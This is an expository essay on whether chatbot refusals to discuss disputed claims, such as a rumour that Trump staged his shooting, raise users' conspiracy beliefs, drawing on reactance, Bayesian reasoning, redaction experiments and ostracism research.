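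In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explained that people gain little by fighting a restriction they can't change, but when they might beat it, wanting the restricted thing more motivates them to fight.

A chatbot's refusal is seldom absolute. The user can reword the question, open another app or use a search engine. So, on a simple reading of Laurin and colleagues, the user should resist the refusal and want the answer more. They also point out that participants in the classic experiment, who came to want the forbidden record more, could have bought it elsewhere.

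But a refusal can also be so easy to get around that it provokes little reactance. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) discusses a later theory of Brehm's, in which motivation is low when an obstacle is trivial or insurmountable and highest in between. A refusal may be a trivial obstacle, because the user can open another app in a few seconds. Brehm also proposed that losing a freedom provokes less reactance when another freedom can meet the same need, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that researchers have barely tested this.

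Together these ideas suggest different reactions for different users:

- A user who knows that another chatbot will answer may feel mild irritation, switch to it and soon forget the refusal.
- A user who keeps rewording the question because the chatbot sometimes gives way has a reason to keep trying, and is probably the most likely to become reactant.
- A user who believes that no chatbot will ever discuss the subject may give up and decide that the question was not important. Her belief would then stay as it was, and if it was false, the refusal would be a missed correction.

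These are predictions, because Laurin and colleagues studied proposed laws, which their participants could not escape by going elsewhere. The censorship experiments also fit their account poorly. Most of the students wanted to hear the speech more, even though they had no obvious way to hear it. The only students who wanted to hear it less had heard that the censorship was temporary, which should have made them resist. Laurin and colleagues acknowledge that how absolute a restriction feels may matter more than how absolute it is.

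In the 1973 experiment, Worchel and Arnold told some students that a group had censored the speech but that the experimenter had decided to play it anyway. This restored the students' freedom to hear it, and their attitudes then depended on what they thought of the censor. Students who disliked the censor moved towards the speech's position, while those who liked the censor moved away from it. A user who gets her answer from another app might likewise stop feeling reactance but still judge the claim partly by her opinion of the company that refused to discuss it.

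Reactance also requires a person to notice the restriction. In *Response to restrictive policies*, Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction. Users should likewise respond favourably to a partial answer if they don't notice what it leaves out.

### Chatbots that object to a choice

In a study published in 2026, *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel measured reactance to a chatbot directly. Each of their 158 participants imagined being someone who had resolved to do something sensible, such as eating less salt, but was now about to do the opposite. They told a chatbot about the plan, and it objected in one of three styles. The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." The polite one began with something like "I respect your choice"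 and suggested an alternative. A third pretended to let its disapproval slip out and then corrected itself. Each participant did this twice, with different plans, and rated the chatbot's objection from 1 to 7:

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

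Politeness had medium-to-large effects in reducing anger (standardised effect 0.70) and perceived threat (0.77). It also made the objection more persuasive, though some participants found the polite chatbot boring. People can evidently feel restricted by a machine, and its wording affects how restricted they feel.

But even the direct chatbot made few people angry. Its average anger rating was 2.45, well below the scale's midpoint of 4. Participants were acting out a role, and users with a real question might react more strongly. The chatbot also never refused to give participants anything, and the study did not measure their beliefs about a disputed fact.

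Cox and colleagues mention two studies that address refusals more directly. In one, people who refused a friend's request with softer words such as "could" or "may" seemed polite, but this did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. In the other, people generally thought robots should refuse inappropriate requests directly and formally. Politeness may therefore help less in refusals than in advice.

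### From orders to refusals

Most research on reactance concerns messages that tell people what to do, but a bare refusal gives no instruction and takes no side. The students in the censorship experiments knew which position someone had kept from them, whereas the woman who asks whether Trump staged the shooting does not know whether the missing answer is yes or no. Reactance may make her want the answer more without making her any surer of what it is. She would become more convinced that he staged it only if she assumed the chatbot was hiding a yes.

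However, even polite disagreement can provoke reactance, without any order being given. Lu and Liang (2023), in *The Integral Effects of Disagreement, Incivility, and Social Endorsement*, showed 418 Americans comments from online political discussions that made no explicit attempt to influence anyone. Both disagreement and rudeness provoked reactance, though rude disagreement unexpectedly provoked less than polite disagreement. A bare refusal differs from these disagreeing comments because it takes no position.

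Reactance studies also usually measure whether people intend to get vaccinated or support a policy, rather than their factual beliefs, and a person can want to break a rule without changing her mind about any fact. The closest evidence on factual beliefs comes from messages telling people that climate scientists agree about climate change. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) concluded that these messages may provoke reactance in conservatives, but found no meta-analytic evidence that they backfire. If a message that openly contradicts people's views can provoke reactance without backfiring, a refusal that contradicts nothing seems even less likely to strengthen a belief through anger alone.

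Repeated refusals might have more effect than a single one. In *The reactive spiral*, 130 people did a writing task, which for some was designed to provoke reactance. They then read a message about a policy that threatened to restrict their choices. When the restriction was large, people who were already reactant felt more threatened and angrier than the others and thought worse of the policy, but they were no more likely to say they would contact the university president about it. A user who gets the same stock reply to several questions in a row could become angrier each time, although nobody in this experiment faced the same restriction twice.

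A moral objection is more like the forceful health messages than a bare refusal is, because it tells the user how she ought to behave and so gives her a position to resist. If chatbots gave moral reasons as often when refusing questions about disputed facts as they do when refusing harmful requests, it would be more plausible that reactance strengthens the user's belief.

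## What people infer when information is withheld

Whether a user infers suppression from a refusal depends on how likely they think a refusal would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Given those two likelihoods, Bayes' rule shows how far a refusal should move the woman's belief that Trump staged the shooting.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a claim that she gives a 10% chance of being true. She thinks the chatbot would refuse her question 80% of the time if the claim were true, because someone would want it hidden, and 40% of the time if it were false, because companies are cautious. Now imagine 1,000 such claims. About 100 are true, and the chatbot refuses to discuss 80 of them. The other 900 are false, and it refuses to discuss 360 of them. That makes 440 refusals, so after a refusal she should put the chance that the claim is true at 80/440, or about 18%.

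Odds make the calculation shorter. The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 10% has odds of 10/90, or 1 to 9. In this form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after the refusal = odds before the refusal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the refusal is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 80/40, or 2. Her odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, which is again 18%. Someone who starts at 60% has odds of 3:2, which double to 3:1, or 75%.

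| Likelihood ratio of the refusal | Belief that starts at 10% | Belief that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 43% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 18% | 75% |
| 4 | 31% | 86% |
| 8 | 47% | 92% |

With a ratio of 2, the first user still thinks the claim is probably false, while the second is now fairly sure it is true. Although both interpret the refusal in the same way, the gap between them grows from 50 points to 57.

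The ratio can also fall below 1. A user might think that if Trump had staged the shooting, it would be widely reported and the chatbot would tell her. If she expects a refusal 20% of the time for a true claim and 40% for a false one, the ratio is 0.5, and a refusal should lower her belief from 10% to about 5%.

Bayes' rule also restricts what she can conclude from an answer. In the example with 1,000 claims, the chatbot answers 560 questions, and only 20 of those concern true claims. So if a refusal raises her belief to 18%, getting any answer should lower it to about 4%, before she considers what the answer contains. A believer who would take both a refusal and a debunking as signs of a cover-up is breaking this rule.

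She may ask two more chatbots and get two more refusals. Multiplying the three ratios, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, would raise her belief from 10% to 47%, but this is valid only if the refusals are independent, and they probably aren't. Companies copy each other's caution, and many chatbots run on the same few models, so one innocent cause could explain all three refusals. She would learn even less by asking the same chatbot again.

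The 80% and 40% are her own guesses, and they depend on how she sees the people in charge. *Free from conspiracies* reports a correlational study in which people who thought their society was freer tended to score lower on conspiracy mentality and to doubt conspiracy theories about vaccines and financial crises. The study could not show which belief led to the other, but it suggests that users could read identical refusals quite differently.

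### Selective refusals and uniform rules

Suppose the woman knows that the chatbot refuses every question about the shooting, whether the claim in the question is true or false. The probability of a refusal is then 100% either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief stays at 10%.

When someone asks a US government agency for records whose existence is sensitive, the agency will "neither confirm nor deny" that it has them. MuckRock's *Zen and the art of the Glomar rejection* describes this reply, which dates from the Cold War. The reply protects the secret only if the agency also gives it when there are no records. If officials said "we have nothing" whenever that was true, anyone who got the other reply would know that the records existed.

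A uniform rule also has to be visible to the user. Someone who gets a single refusal can't tell whether the chatbot refuses the whole topic or only the claim she asked about. She could find out by asking about a rival rumour, such as the claim that the Secret Service let the attack happen, but few people are likely to test a chatbot this way.

A refusal is much more suspicious when it comes from a chatbot that readily debunks similar claims. Suppose she has seen it debunk nine out of ten false political rumours, so she estimates a 10% chance that it would refuse to discuss a false one. If she thinks it would refuse 40% of the time when the rumour is true, a refusal is four times as likely for a true rumour as for a false one, and her belief in the rumour rises from 10% to 31%. This chatbot refuses less often than the one in the first example, whether the claim is true or false, but each refusal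 is stronger evidence that the claim is true. A company that cuts back on refusals but keeps a few for the most sensitive subjects could therefore make the remaining ones more suspicious.

Gemini was selective in this way in the 2024 audit, when it debunked the rumour about Hurricane Milton but refused to discuss others.

Users have reason for some suspicion when a chatbot refuses selectively, even if nobody is hiding anything. If a chatbot debunks whatever it can, a refusal suggests that the evidence against that claim is weaker or less settled than usual. Meta gave roughly that explanation for its chatbot's silence about the shooting. A user could reasonably become a little less sure that the rumour was false, but would be wrong to conclude that someone was hiding the truth just because nobody had established it yet.

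Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that attaching warnings to some fake headlines made people rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. A headline may lack a warning because fact-checkers approved it or because they never checked it. Users face a similar ambiguity when a chatbot that usually debunks false claims does not debunk a particular claim. But a refusal is more noticeable than a missing warning, so the effect may differ in size.

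Even when a rule is uniform, a user may still wonder why the company chose that topic. The America.gov chatbot's second reply ruled out all analysis of past elections, which appears to treat claims of fraud and claims of a fair election alike. But for someone who had seen the earlier answer it replaced, the second reply would be evidence against the fraud claim.

### What a reason can change

A credible innocent reason for refusing lowers the ratio because it makes a refusal more likely when the claim is false. Suppose the chatbot says it doesn't discuss recent attacks because early reports are often wrong, a reason the woman hadn't considered. If she now expects a refusal 70% of the time for a false claim instead of 40%, and still 80% for a true one, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.14, and her belief rises only from 10% to about 11%. If she thinks there is an even chance that this is the real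 reason, she might expect a refusal 55% of the time for a false claim, halfway between 40% and 70%. The ratio is then 1.45, and her belief rises to about 14%.

This works only if the reason tells her something new. If she had already allowed for corporate caution in her 40%, hearing the company mention it would change nothing, unless a company with something to hide would be less likely to say it. Even someone running a cover-up can say "we want to be accurate", so a reason she can check is better evidence. If a chatbot says it refuses all questions about the shooting, she can test that by asking another one. Checking can also discredit a reason, as with the GPT-4.1 refusals that gave an article's length as the reason when the model had repeated longer ones.

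People's reactions to secrecy also depend on the reason given for it. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* reports a survey experiment in which respondents read randomly assigned justifications for a government's decision to negotiate in secret. They generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. A chatbot that refuses because a subject is "controversial" gives a reason close to avoiding criticism, the one respondents liked least. However, the experiment measured whether people thought secrecy was legitimate, and someone can find secrecy illegitimate without forming a view of what it hides.

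### Black boxes that hid nothing

The redaction experiments by Nyhan and colleagues are the best direct test of whether people make this inference. The researchers expected readers to reason along the lines of "if a document is redacted, then the government must have something to hide". They chose the crash of TWA Flight 800 because the conspiracy theory about it was well established, fairly plausible, not tied to either political party, and not so famous that people had fixed opinions. The theory that Trump staged his own shooting is newer and much more partisan, so people may respond differently to secrecy about it.

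For the first experiment, in spring 2014, Nyhan and colleagues recruited 2,524 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Americans in general. The three documents were a transcript of radio traffic at the time of the crash, a summary of the radar evidence, and the official conclusion that the fuel tank had exploded. Readers then judged how likely five statements were, including that a mechanical failure had caused the explosion, that the US military had shot the plane down, and that the government was covering up the cause.

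Since the boxes hid no words, any difference between the two document groups must come from the boxes or from chance. But nobody had given a reason for the redactions, which alone might have made readers suspicious. So in August 2015 Nyhan and colleagues ran the experiment again with 2,515 new participants. This time, the redacted documents came with the note about aviation safety and national security. According to their appendix, it mentioned "details of airline procedures and military operations" that had to stay secret.

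| What the group read | 2014, no reason: average belief (1–6) | 2014: share above midpoint | 2015, official reason: average belief (1–6) | 2015: share above midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes (control) | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Clean documents | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 | 24% |

In both 2014 and 2015, belief was higher among people who read redacted documents than among those who read unredacted ones. But it was no higher on average than in the control group, which read recipes, for any of the five statements in either year.

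The correction kept more of its effect in 2015. The boxes cancelled about half of it, compared with about 70% in 2014, and readers of the redacted documents ended up with clearly lower belief than the control group. The experiments can't show that the official reason caused this improvement. The boxes raised average belief by 0.19 points in 2014 and 0.14 in 2015, each with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.06, so chance could easily produce the 0.05 difference. People also weren't randomly assigned to get a reason or not, since the two versions ran more than a year apart with different participants.

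Likelihood ratios help explain why the effect persisted despite a plausible official reason. An agency that had covered up a Navy missile strike would probably also cite national security. The note also mentioned military operations, which may have made the missile theory seem more plausible.

Inattention doesn't seem to explain why the redacted documents corrected fewer beliefs. The boxes could have put people off reading without making them suspect a cover-up, but in 2014 people spent an average of 285 seconds on the redacted documents and 287 on the clean ones, and in 2015 there was again no significant difference.

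The answers to individual statements also suggest that the boxes made readers suspicious of the government, and did not simply reduce their confidence in the technical evidence. In 2014 the boxes had their largest effects on belief that the government was covering up the cause (0.27 points) and that it was involved in the explosion (0.26). They had less effect on whether people blamed a mechanical failure (0.16). The order was similar in 2015. The differences between these effects are too small to be sure of.

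Nyhan and colleagues predicted that the redaction boxes would affect people with a strong conspiracy mentality more than others. They measured this mentality beforehand by asking participants whether a small, secretive group decides much of what happens in the world and whether politics is a struggle between good and evil. People who tended to agree were more inclined to believe in a Flight 800 conspiracy whatever they read, but the boxes did not reliably affect them more. The effect was 0.15 points smaller for them than for other participants in 2014 and 0.11 points larger in 2015. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they average roughly zero. Suspicion of redactions therefore isn't confined to people with a strong conspiracy mentality, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

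A redacted document is most like a chatbot's partial answer with a visible gap, because readers of the redacted version still received all the evidence against the conspiracy. A bare refusal is more like a page that is entirely black. No group in these experiments saw black boxes without the documents, so the effect of that on belief is unknown. If the boxes had still added 0.19 points, with no evidence to offset them, that group would have believed the conspiracy more than the control group did, as the strong claim predicts. But the boxes might have had less effect without an official account for readers to doubt.

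Nyhan and colleagues think their results probably understate the effect of redactions in practice, since real redactions remove actual text. They also expect news coverage of redactions to make people more suspicious than the documents themselves do. In *New Monkey Cage*, a blog post about an article written with two of the former students on the project, Nyhan applied the findings to the "28 pages", a section of a 2002 congressional inquiry into the 9/11 attacks. The US government kept it secret, allegedly to protect relations with Saudi Arabia, and the secrecy fed claims that officials were hiding Saudi complicity. Even that supposedly innocent reason suggested that the pages contained something embarrassing to Saudi Arabia.

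More recently, in January 2026, the US Department of Justice released over 3 million pages about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In *From Epstein to Everything*, DiResta describes the release as ideal raw material for conspiracy theorists because it was huge, badly organised and full of redactions, some of which failed to hide the text. Neither this case nor the 28 pages has a control group. People would certainly have speculated about both subjects without any redactions, and Epstein's crimes were real.

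No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the redaction effect. The 2015 experiment was itself a replication, with a large new sample and preregistered predictions, so the basic finding is reasonably secure for Flight 800. Researchers don't yet know whether it holds for other events, other countries or chatbots.

Nyhan and colleagues advise governments to be more open when they release documents to counter false beliefs. Their results support this advice if it means releasing documents without visible redactions. Openness in general may help less. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) reports two survey experiments in which making people aware of their right to request government records did not increase their trust. A company that publishes its chatbot's rules somewhere on its website may likewise gain little trust from users who get a refusal.

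### When people don't notice silence

Economists have studied a simpler kind of withholding, in which one person knows something and can choose whether to reveal it. Their theory predicts that people should assume the worst when that person stays silent. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, and the seller knows it, can prove it, and wants buyers to think it is as high as possible. If buyers assumed that a silent seller had average quality, 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 would reveal it. Buyers would then expect a 2 from the remaining silent sellers, so sellers with a 3 would reveal their quality too. The average among silent sellers would fall to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to speak, so buyers should infer that a silent seller has a 1.

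Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this theory with a simple game between senders, who had private information, and receivers, who had to act on what the senders chose to reveal. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information. The senders seemed to understand this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average.

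These receivers inferred too little from silence, while the readers of the Flight 800 documents became suspicious of black boxes that hid nothing. The two findings are compatible. The boxes moved average belief by less than a fifth of a point on a six-point scale, so many readers may have inferred nothing from them. Black boxes are also easier to notice than an absence of information. The readers had just seen an article that mentioned claims of a cover-up, but the receivers had no conspiracy theory to explain the silence.

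A chatbot's refusal resembles both cases. It is as visible as a black box, but the user may have no particular explanation in mind. The woman who has been reading that a shooting was staged already has a cover-up in mind, while someone who asks out of idle curiosity may simply move on, as many of the receivers in effect did.

Some evidence suggests that chatbot users, too, infer less from refusals than they could. If a chatbot declines to answer when it is unsure, its other answers should be more reliable. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate replies from chatbots that refused often, occasionally or never. People did not rate answers from the chatbots that refused as more accurate than answers from those that never did. However, the researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics, so the participants had little reason to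 suspect a cover-up.

People may also overrate information they believe someone wanted to keep secret. In an article for The New York Times, psychologists described experiments in which people judged information to be of higher quality simply because it was labelled "secret". They call this the secrecy heuristic. It could affect a user after a refusal, even if she drew no conclusion from the refusal itself. If a website later offers her "what the chatbots won't tell you", she could give a rumour more credence because it seems forbidden.

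The receivers in the disclosure game became more sceptical when they got repeated feedback, but chatbot users seldom get any. A buyer eventually finds out what a silent seller was hiding, but the woman may never find out why the chatbot refused her question or what it would otherwise have told her, so she can't learn from experience how suspicious to be of a refusal.

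## Why conspiracy believers may take a refusal as proof

A user who never learns why a chatbot refused her question has to guess, and someone who believes in a cover-up may guess that the refusal is part of it. If powerful people had staged the attempt on Trump's life, they would hide the evidence and try to keep officials, newspapers and perhaps chatbots quiet about it. A believer therefore expects little evidence and a lot of silence, and finding both seems to confirm the theory. This reasoning is self-sealing, because whatever she finds appears to support the theory. According to *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, conspiracy theories are the only theories that predict a lack of evidence for them and even evidence against them.

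### When suspicion is reasonable

Philosophers disagree about whether self-sealing reasoning is always a mistake, because real conspirators do hide evidence. *Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley, 1999) argues that conspiracy theorists rely mainly on "errant data", facts that the official account contradicts or leaves unexplained. After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, for instance, they pointed to early news reports that a federal law-enforcement agency had received a warning. The official account did not explain these reports, so they concluded that officials were deliberately ignoring them.

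A refusal can also become errant data. The ordinary account of the Trump shooting doesn't explain why a talkative chatbot won't discuss it, but a cover-up does. Keeley answers such arguments by saying that even the best theory should leave some data unexplained, because some data are always wrong. One could add that some data are unrelated to the event, since a chatbot may refuse because its maker worries about bad publicity.

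But Keeley also defends conspiracy theorists against the common complaint that nothing could prove them wrong. Conspirators try to avoid detection, unlike the neutrinos that physicists find hard to detect. Richard Nixon did divert investigators during Watergate, and anyone who had insisted on a theory that evidence could easily refute might have given up too early. So it can be reasonable to discount some evidence against a conspiracy.

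Keeley thinks the problem with a conspiracy theory arises later, as the evidence fails to appear and the list of conspirators grows. In the Oklahoma City case, the theorists began by suspecting a few agents. When the FBI investigated and reported no conspiracy, they had to add the FBI, and then the journalists who must have found out and said nothing. Each addition should have made the theory less believable, since somebody in a large organisation usually talks. Believers also had to distrust more and more of the institutions they rely on for everything else they know.

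The woman also has to believe in a larger plot if she takes a refusal as proof. She has to add Google when Gemini refuses her, and Meta when its chatbot refuses too. If Perplexity then answers that there is no evidence for the theory, she has to add Perplexity as well.

*Conspiracy Theories* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2009) considers what governments should do about such theories. It argues that most people who hold false ones are neither mentally ill nor simply irrational. They have a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they have few sources of information and what they learn from them is wrong. Their belief may be justified by what they have heard, even though it is unjustified by what the wider society knows.

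Sunstein and Vermeule also accept that distrust makes sense in a country without a free press. A user who suspects political pressure when DeepSeek's model refuses a text about Taiwan is probably right. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objects that their argument depends on using "conspiracy theory" in two senses, and so encourages people to treat all such theories as objectionable.

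Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, takes the strictest view, defining a conspiracy theory as a way of holding a belief. Someone holds one if she believes in a conspiracy and uses the conspiracy itself to dismiss any contrary evidence she could normally come across. Formally, P(C|E) = P(C), which means that learning the contrary evidence, E, does not change the probability she gives the conspiracy, C. Two people can therefore believe the same story about the shooting, but only the one who would never give it up holds a conspiracy theory in this sense.

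Napolitano argues that nobody can rationally hold such a belief, because only two things could justify ignoring all the evidence. One is certainty, which nobody can have about a secret plot. The other is that all contrary evidence is equally likely whether or not the conspiracy is real. This is only true of a theory too vague to predict anything, such as "someone is hiding the truth about 9/11". A more specific theory, such as one that names the explosive that brought down the Twin Towers, makes predictions that could prove false.

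The claim "They are hiding something about the shooting" is compatible with any reply a chatbot could give, including a refusal. The woman could test the more specific theory that Google blocks questions about the shooting to protect Trump by asking about a rumour that would embarrass his opponents. Another refusal would count against her theory.

Keeley and Napolitano reach more similar conclusions than their language suggests. Keeley defends some resistance to evidence but thinks believers must eventually give up the theory, while Napolitano condemns total resistance but accepts that a real conspiracy would justify some resistance. They disagree most clearly about whether evidence against a theory can ever count in its favour. Keeley writes that conspiracy theorists can and ought to read it that way. Napolitano finds this hard to make sense of and thinks such evidence can at most be neutral.

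This dispute doesn't apply to a refusal, because a refusal contains no evidence against the theory. Even by Napolitano's standard, the woman may treat it as support if she has good reason to think that a refusal is more likely when the theory is true. But if a refusal raises her belief, Bayes' rule requires a debunking to lower it, so she can't also dismiss debunkings by saying "they would say that anyway".

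### Seeing the company as part of the plot

Governments sometimes ignore a conspiracy theory to avoid lending it credibility, which is also why companies build chatbots to refuse. Sunstein and Vermeule explain that a rebuttal may lead people to infer that officials find the theory plausible, or that many others already believe it. But if the government stays silent, the public may conclude that the theory is too ludicrous to deserve an answer, or that the government has no evidence against it, and the theory's promoters will encourage the second conclusion. Sunstein and Vermeule recommend that officials rebut more theories than they otherwise would, so that no single rebuttal stands out.

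Silence seems a worse choice for a chatbot than for a government. The user raised the subject, so an answer doesn't suggest that the company singled the theory out. A chatbot's refusal is also less likely than a government's silence to suggest that the theory is too silly to discuss, since chatbots readily answer silly questions. In the 2024 audit, for example, they debunked the claim that officials spray harmful substances from aircraft. And a refused user always knows that she got no answer, whereas most people never notice that a government has ignored a rumour.

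Whether a believer suspects a cover-up depends partly on whom she counts among the conspirators. *Not Just Asking Questions* (Lyons, Merola and Reifler, 2018) cites research that describes conspiracy mentality as a bias against powerful actors, which leads people to accuse them of collusion. A large AI company is a powerful actor, so someone with this bias may see its chatbot as a mouthpiece even before it refuses to answer. Formal independence may not prevent this suspicion. Sunstein and Vermeule recount that when the magazine *Popular Mechanics* rebutted theories about 9/11, believers claimed that one of its reporters was a cousin of the Secretary of Homeland Security.

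The likelihood ratio from the previous section can account for this distrust. Suppose the woman expects a chatbot to refuse 90% of the time if its maker is helping to hide the truth, and 40% of the time otherwise, out of ordinary caution. If the claim is false, there is nothing to hide, so she expects a refusal 40% of the time. If the claim is true, her expectation depends on how likely she thinks the company is to be helping to hide it. If she puts that chance at 10%, she expects a refusal 45% of the time (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 40%), so the ratio is 45/40, or about 1.1.

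| Chance that the company would be in on it, if the claim is true | Likelihood ratio | Belief that starts at 10% | Belief that starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11% | 63% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 71% |
| 80% | 2 | 18% | 75% |

Someone who strongly suspects the politicians but trusts the company should therefore learn almost nothing from a refusal.

The experiment by Lyons and colleagues supports the idea that distrust of particular organisations matters. In January 2018, they showed 1,018 Americans news reports about the Zika epidemic in Brazil. Some reports spelled out a conspiracy theory that a biotechnology company had spread the virus with genetically modified mosquitoes so its parent company could sell a vaccine. Others only hinted at it by mentioning that the company had released mosquitoes before the outbreak and quoting a politician asking "who benefits?"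 Half of the people who read either version then read a fact-check.

Both the full theory and the hints increased conspiracy belief, and the fact-check generally worked against both. People's feelings about the media and drug companies affected how they responded to the full theory and its correction. By analogy, feelings about AI companies may affect how people respond to a chatbot, although nobody in this experiment used one.

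The result for hints is also relevant to refusals, because both leave readers to work out the conspiracy for themselves. But these hints came with several suspicious details, whereas a refusal supplies only one. The user most at risk is probably someone who has already read the details elsewhere and asks a chatbot to check them. If the chatbot refuses, she is left with the hints and misses the correction.

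### Being turned away

A refusal might also make people more conspiratorial by making them feel excluded. Princeton University's *Social Exclusion Leads to Conspiratorial Thinking, Study Finds* (2017) describes two studies of the link between exclusion and conspiracy belief by the psychologists Damaris Graeupner and Alin Coman. In one, 119 people recruited online wrote about a recent unpleasant event involving a close friend and rated how excluded they felt. They then rated how much they believed that drug companies withhold cures for financial reasons, that governments influence people with subliminal messages, and that events in the Bermuda Triangle are evidence of the paranormal. Those who felt more excluded believed these claims more.

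That result is only a correlation, so Graeupner and Coman ran an experiment with Princeton students. (The university puts their number at 120, and Pacific Standard's *Social Exclusion Breeds Conspiratorial Thinking* at 102.) Each student wrote two paragraphs about themselves, which two others in the room would supposedly read before choosing a partner for a task. The researchers then told some students, picked at random, that the others had chosen them, told some that they had not, and told a control group nothing. The rejected students scored higher on the same kinds of belief. Graeupner and Coman think that exclusion makes people look for meaning, which a conspiracy theory can provide. However, one of the three claims they asked students about is a superstition rather than a conspiracy theory.

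Poon, Chen and Wong published four further studies in 2020, with 643 participants in all. The first found that, among 211 Americans, those who had been ostracised more often also felt more vulnerable and were more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, according to Dame Magazine's *The Brain Science Behind Conspiracy Theories* (2020). Poon described the later experiments in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, participants made a social media profile and connected with 11 people, then saw that either five of them or only one had "liked" it. In another, participants recalled either being ostracised, being in physical pain or visiting a supermarket. In both experiments, ostracism increased belief in conspiracy theories, including ones about the deaths of Princess Diana and Martin Luther King. In the last study, ostracised people who had thought about their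 most important values believed fewer of the theories than those who had not.

Other findings are less consistent. Van Prooijen (2016), in *Sometimes inclusion breeds suspicion*, predicted and found that messages of inclusion led people who are unsure of themselves to stronger conspiracy beliefs than messages of exclusion did. Van Prooijen's explanation, as PsyPost summarises it, is that conspiracy beliefs come from uncertainty combined with concern for other people. Blevins (2025), in *The Effect of Self-Esteem and Social Ostracism on Conspiratorial Thinking*, an undergraduate thesis, found no effect of exclusion, but the procedure failed to make participants feel excluded, so the result is weak evidence either way.

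Larger studies suggest that the effect is real but weak. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath et al., 2024) used three years of data from New Zealand and found that when a person's sense of belonging or control fell, their conspiracy belief tended to rise slightly afterwards. *Reasons to believe* (Biddlestone, Green and Douglas, 2025), a meta-analysis of 279 studies with 137,406 participants, examined many psychological motives for conspiracy belief. It found weaker links in experiments than in correlational studies, and results varied considerably.

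Being turned away by a chatbot resembles these situations in some ways. Poon and colleagues produced an effect with only a few missing "likes" from strangers on a screen, so exclusion doesn't have to be dramatic or face to face. A refusal also takes away some of the user's control. But Poon and colleagues' participants thought other people had judged them, while a chatbot that says "I can't help with that" has turned down a question and would probably say the same to anyone. A moral objection is closer to exclusion because it implies something about the person who asked.

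None of these experiments tested rejection by a machine. If a refusal did feel like exclusion, it would probably make the user a little more receptive to conspiracy theories in general. The ostracised participants became more suspicious about Princess Diana, who had nothing to do with their unpopular profiles. Feeling excluded therefore gives the woman no particular reason to become surer that Trump staged the shooting, whereas inferring suppression does.

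Repeated refusals might matter more if they add to a believer's existing sense that society has no place for her. *Perceived Social Isolation and Conspiracy Mentality* notes that persistently isolated people often report greater mistrust of official sources. The kind of isolation seems to matter. In the research covered in PsyPost's *Two distinct forms of isolation predict belief in conspiracy theories*, people who felt left behind by society were more prone to conspiracy thinking, while loneliness made no significant difference once the researchers had accounted for other factors.

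### Firm believers and undecided users

If conspiracy theories were as self-sealing in practice as they are in principle, corrections would regularly strengthen belief in them. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler reported that some corrections did make misperceptions worse, which became known as the backfire effect. Lyons and colleagues cite later work by Wood and Porter as evidence that corrections are more effective than researchers had first feared, and their own fact-check did not generally backfire either. But they chose an obscure theory that few Americans cared about, so their participants had little reason to defend it.

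The rarity of backfire is only partly reassuring about refusals, which supply no evidence to offset any suspicion they arouse.

Believers are also less committed than the philosophers' examples suggest. Napolitano's evidence that they dismiss all counterevidence comes largely from the common experience of arguing with them. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* reports an experiment with people who rated their agreement with a conspiracy theory between 6 and 9 out of 10. A chatbot asked some of them for their reasons and then their doubts, without offering any facts. Others reflected on their reasons or doubts alone. Belief fell on average in every group, and about as much when people reflected on ordinary beliefs, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism.

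The exceptions were the people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, whose beliefs did not weaken significantly. There were signs that some of those beliefs grew stronger. For these people, thinking about a belief may only make it fit more closely with the rest of their worldview, and thinking about a refusal could do the same. The experiment also excluded anyone who had rated a theory 10 out of 10, so its results don't cover the firmest believers.

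The firmest believers have the least room to become more convinced. Suppose people think a refusal is twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Someone who is already 98% sure then rises only to 99%. The largest rise is about 17 points, from about 41% to 59%. A committed believer may call a refusal proof and post a screenshot of it to persuade others, even though her own belief hardly changes.

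The theory therefore predicts the largest rise in belief among people who are undecided about the claim but already distrust the company. They also need to have a cover-up in mind and to have seen the same chatbot answer similar questions. Someone who is curious but doesn't distrust the company should change her mind very little. If the claim is false, the main harm to her is that she misses a correction.

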